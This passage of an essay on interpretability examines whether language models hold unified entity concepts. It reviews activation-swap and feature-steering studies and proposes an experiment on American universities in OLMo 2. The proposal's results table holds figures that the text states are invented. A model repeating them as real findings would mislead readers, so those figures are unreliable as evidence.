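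RAVEL measures how well methods separate attributes, whereas the entity-concept account predicts that changing some internal state will change them all. The most relevant result is therefore the baseline, in which Huang and colleagues replaced all the activations at the last token of the name with the donor's. It scored 40.5% on average over five types of entity. This swap is the same whichever attribute is tested, so Cause is the share of answers that switch to the donor's, and Iso is the share that stay the same. The score is the average of the two shares, so they add up to 81%, and at least about a fifth of the answers became something else. One likely reason is that the model could still read the earlier tokens of the original name.

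*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses a version of the test in which half of the questions are about the attribute that should change. The score alone can't distinguish an intervention that did nothing from one that changed every answer to the donor's, because each would get roughly half of the questions right.

The attributes of cities also became easier to separate in later layers. For the country, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The model may first identify the city and then compute its attributes, or the search for directions may work less well in early layers.

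### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, swapped features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found a group of features for Texas that contributed to this answer, and a corresponding group for California in a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

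The prompt never names Texas, so these features can't simply be responding to the word in the text. The model had reached a representation of the state from a description of it. But it also used a shortcut that didn't involve this representation, and the researchers sometimes needed a stronger intervention to insert a place that wasn't a US state. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes. The experiment also covers only one attribute of the state. A test of whether the model has a concept of Texas would use the same features to change its answers about the governor and largest city too.

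Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, came closer to this with ten countries and three attributes. In Gemma 2 2B, they looked for groups of features that were active together. The group for China was the same whether the prompt asked about its capital or currency. They switched off one country's group and strengthened another's. The answer changed to the second country's in 98% of cases for capitals, 93% for currencies and 96% for languages. The failures add up to 13%, so if the three figures cover the same pairs of countries, all three answers changed in at least 87% of them.

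This is good evidence that a model can use one internal cause to answer several questions. It's weaker evidence that the cause represents the country, since most of the groups start in the model's first layer, where a feature may just respond to the word "China". Deng and colleagues didn't use alternative names for the country, which would have helped to distinguish a response to the country from a response to the word.

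### How much a swap carries over

Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, replaced the activations at every token of a name in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They took the replacements from a prompt that asked a different question about another entity. In 92% to 97% of cases, the model gave the same answer as when they changed the name in the text to that of the other entity. They used only facts the model already knew and counted only the first token of the answer.

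That success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because replacing all of a name's activations in the earliest layers is almost the same as typing a different name. Any model that answers questions about both entities will then give the second entity's answer, whichever account is right. Swaps in later layers are more informative, but only until the information the model needs has reached the end of the prompt. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) found that swaps at the entity's token worked 90% to 100% of the time in the early and middle layers of four models, but only 2% to 4% of the time in late ones.

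Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, measured how much of an entity's effect carries over from one question to another. In one example, they replaced the software library SLIB with JDeveloper in a question about one attribute, such as the programming language, and recorded how the activations changed. They then added that change halfway through the model while it answered a question about another attribute, such as the developer, and compared the result with what happens when the second question itself names JDeveloper.

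In Qwen and Llama models given plain text, this reduced the error by 38% to 51%, compared with predicting that nothing would change. But part of that success was indiscriminate. Suppose $\delta_1$ is how far the developer question moves towards "Oracle Corporation" and away from "Java", and $\delta_2$ is how far the language question moves towards "Java" and away from "Oracle Corporation". Chen and colleagues split the two into

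$$s = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_2}{2}$$

If each question moves towards its own right answer by 2, then $s = 2$ and $h = 0$. If both move towards "Oracle Corporation" by 2, then $s = 0$ and $h = 2$. In the smallest models, the transferred change mainly reproduced $h$, as expected under the word-association account. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it also reduced the error in $s$ by 34% to 36% on new entities, while a change taken from a different replacement made little difference. Larger models may therefore use an entity's state in a more question-specific way, though the evidence comes from only two models.

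### A proposed study of American universities

A reader with access to a large graphics card could combine these methods in a study of universities. The study is only a proposal, and every result given for it is invented.

The study needs a model whose training text is public. The research institute Ai2 publishes the weights, training data and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, and Heineman (2026) presents the newer Olmo 3 as equally open. OLMo 2 13B is more convenient because it has an index in infini-gram, a search engine for very large collections of text. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists the index as covering about 4.6 trillion tokens. The query "Cornell University AND 1865" counts how often the two terms occur within 100 tokens of each other.

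In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often subjects and answers occurred together in OLMo's training text for each of 25 relations. They also fitted a linear rule from the subject's activations to the answer and tested how often they could use it to switch the model's answer to another subject's. The rule's success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the co-occurrence counts. In OLMo-7B, the rule worked consistently for relations whose subjects and answers occurred together at least about 1,000 times on average. That number is a sensible starting point for separating common facts from rare ones, although it describes whole relations in an older model.

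The universities should all be American, so that a probe can't score well just by recognising the country. They fall into five groups:

| Group | Examples | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Name gives the city | Boston University, University of Pittsburgh | How much the name helps |
| Name doesn't give the city | Cornell University, Purdue University | Knowledge beyond the name |
| Several names | MIT and Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Whether different names lead to one state |
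| Namesakes | Cornell University and Cornell College | Whether similar names lead to different states |
| Invented | "Tarrow Vale University" | What the model guesses from a name alone |

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) removes ambiguous names such as Amsterdam from its version of RAVEL. That makes sense for data with one correct answer per name, but in the university test, shared names are among the hardest and most useful cases.

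Each of the first two groups should include both frequently and rarely mentioned universities. Some should also be paired so that both names appear equally often with their founding years, but one university has more text about it. These pairs would test whether the extra text helps the model recall the founding year.

The six attributes are the city, state, founding year, first president, current president and team nickname. The founder would be a poor choice because a name like "Cornell" reveals Ezra Cornell. So would an attribute with few possible values. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) notes that accuracy on the continent question is high partly because there are only six possible answers. City and state are deliberately linked, but the other four attributes are hard to infer from them or from each other.

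### Four measurements

1. Probe. Train linear probes for location and founding year on several thousand other American colleges, then test them on the chosen universities. Compare them with probes on static entity vectors, and check how well they order universities within a state.
2. Agreement across names. Put each name in the same neutral sentences and save the activations at its last token. For each name, find the most similar activations from a different name, and count how often they belong to the same university rather than a namesake.
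3. State swap. Replace one university's activations with another's and ask about all six attributes.
4. Edit. Teach the model a new city for each university, using training documents that leave out the consequences. Then ask for the state and nearest airport, test sentences with "is not", and check the founding year and the namesakes. The unedited model should answer the same questions, including those with "is not".

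The swap needs two versions. In the first, the experimenters replace all the activations at the last token of the name. This mainly checks that swapping works, because facts that collect at that token would move together even if they were unconnected. In the second, they use a separate set of universities to find directions that change the model's answer about the city, without requiring its other answers to stay the same. They then copy only the components along those directions and ask the model about all six attributes.

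Suppose the donor is Johns Hopkins University, which opened in Baltimore in 1876. If the city components carry only a location, the model should place Cornell in Baltimore but still date it to 1865. If they carry the identity of the university, the model should also change the date to 1876.

| Measurement | Word-association account | Separate-facts account | Entity-concept account |
|---|---|---|---|
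| Probe | No better than static entity vectors | Better on both attributes | Better on both attributes |
| Agreement across names | Names that share words have similar states | Each name may have its own state | All of a university's names have similar states, unlike its namesake's |
| Swap of city components | Words linked to the donor become likelier, whatever the question | City changes, perhaps with the state, but the rest mostly don't | In some layer all six answers change together, whichever name the donor has |
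| Edit of the city | New city also follows "is not" and spreads to namesakes | City changes, but state and airport mostly don't | State and airport change too, under every name, while the founding year and namesakes don't |

The founding year is useful because the entity-concept account predicts that it should change after a swap but not after an edit. A swap makes the model answer about a different university, while an edit changes one other fact about the same university. A crude link between words would have trouble producing both results.

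### Reading one row

These numbers are invented. They show how many answers, out of 100 pairs of universities, changed to the donor's after a swap in layer 16.

| Swap | City | State | Founding year | First president | Current president | Team nickname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the last token | 92 | 90 | 75 | 70 | 72 | 81 |
| City components only | 83 | 80 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

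Copying the city components (second row) changed the city 83 times, 90% as often as the whole swap (first row). It changed the founding year only 9 times, 12% as often. The whole swap changed the year 75 times, so the model could use a new year at this layer, and the city components mostly didn't contain one.

This would favour the separate-facts account, but the model might have used one representation of the university in an earlier layer and already retrieved its attributes by layer 16. The experimenters should repeat the search in earlier layers. If the city components changed the founding year 60 times in layer 8, mostly for pairs in which they also changed the city, the entity-concept account would be more plausible. It would be hard to defend if the city and founding year never changed together in any layer.

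If the whole swap had instead changed only 10 founding years, we could learn almost nothing from the 9 in the second row about how the model connects the two facts. The year might just be hard to change at that token, as Huang and colleagues found with birth years.

### Results that would count against each account

If swapping in the activations for "MIT" changed all six answers to the right ones for Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the result would be hard to explain by word association. The two names share no words, and a general push towards words linked to MIT wouldn't produce a year in answer to one question and a nickname in answer to another. But MIT is so famous that its short name has strong associations of its own, so the result would be more convincing for a university whose alternative name rarely occurs near the answers.

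Researchers can use the index to look for such cases. Suppose a college's current name occurs near its founding year in the training text, but its old name never does. If the model gives the right year under the old name, and changing the same internal components changes the answer under both names, the model has probably combined what it learned under the two names. That would count strongly against the view that it stores separate facts for each name.

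The entity-concept account would lose support if the whole swap worked for every attribute but no smaller set of components in any layer moved several attributes together. It would also lose support if the model's answers about a university depended on which name the question used, even when the names were all common in the training text. One negative result wouldn't be decisive, since a concept could be spread over several tokens. Failures only for rarely mentioned universities would suggest that the model has concepts of some universities but not others.

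### How the study could mislead

As Makelov and colleagues showed, the search for directions could produce one that changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the experimenters should test the directions on new universities and new wordings, and compare them with random directions. Agarwal's controls are also worth copying. Replacing a state with itself should change nothing, and replacing it with random numbers shouldn't produce the donor's answers. An invented university would be another control, because its state contains no facts to transfer.

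Searching for a university's name can also count passages that aren't about it. A search for "Washington University" also finds "George Washington University", and a passage with both "Cornell" and "1865" may be about the end of the Civil War. When either of two terms has more than 50,000 matches, Infini-gram estimates how often they occur together, which can produce a false zero, according to its documentation. In another collection of text, "University of Washington" alone occurs 2,349,754 times, far above that limit. Before treating a zero as real, the experimenters should raise the limit, widen the search beyond 100 tokens and read a sample of the passages.

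The result could also depend on the choice of model. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026), swapping one part of the attention calculation made Qwen2.5 give the other prompt's answer 90% of the time, but OLMo 2 only 50%. A weak result in OLMo might reflect how that model processes text rather than a lack of concepts. A swap can also only change answers that the model can recall, so the test would exclude many rare universities and keep the ones whose facts the model recalls best.

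Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* suggests that an edit may work by corrupting the model's representation of the entity at a point that many facts pass through. If an edit that moved Cornell to Chicago also changed the model's answers about the university's founding year and first president, those answers might share a cause, but the edit would have damaged the representation rather than updated it. The experimenters should check whether the new answers are right for some other university or simply wrong.

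With six attributes, dozens of layers and five groups of universities, some comparisons will look impressive by chance. Chen and colleagues ran 223 planned tests, and 26 of their conclusions changed when they corrected for the number of tests. Anyone running this study should use one set of universities to choose the layer and the main comparisons, write down those choices, and test them on another set.
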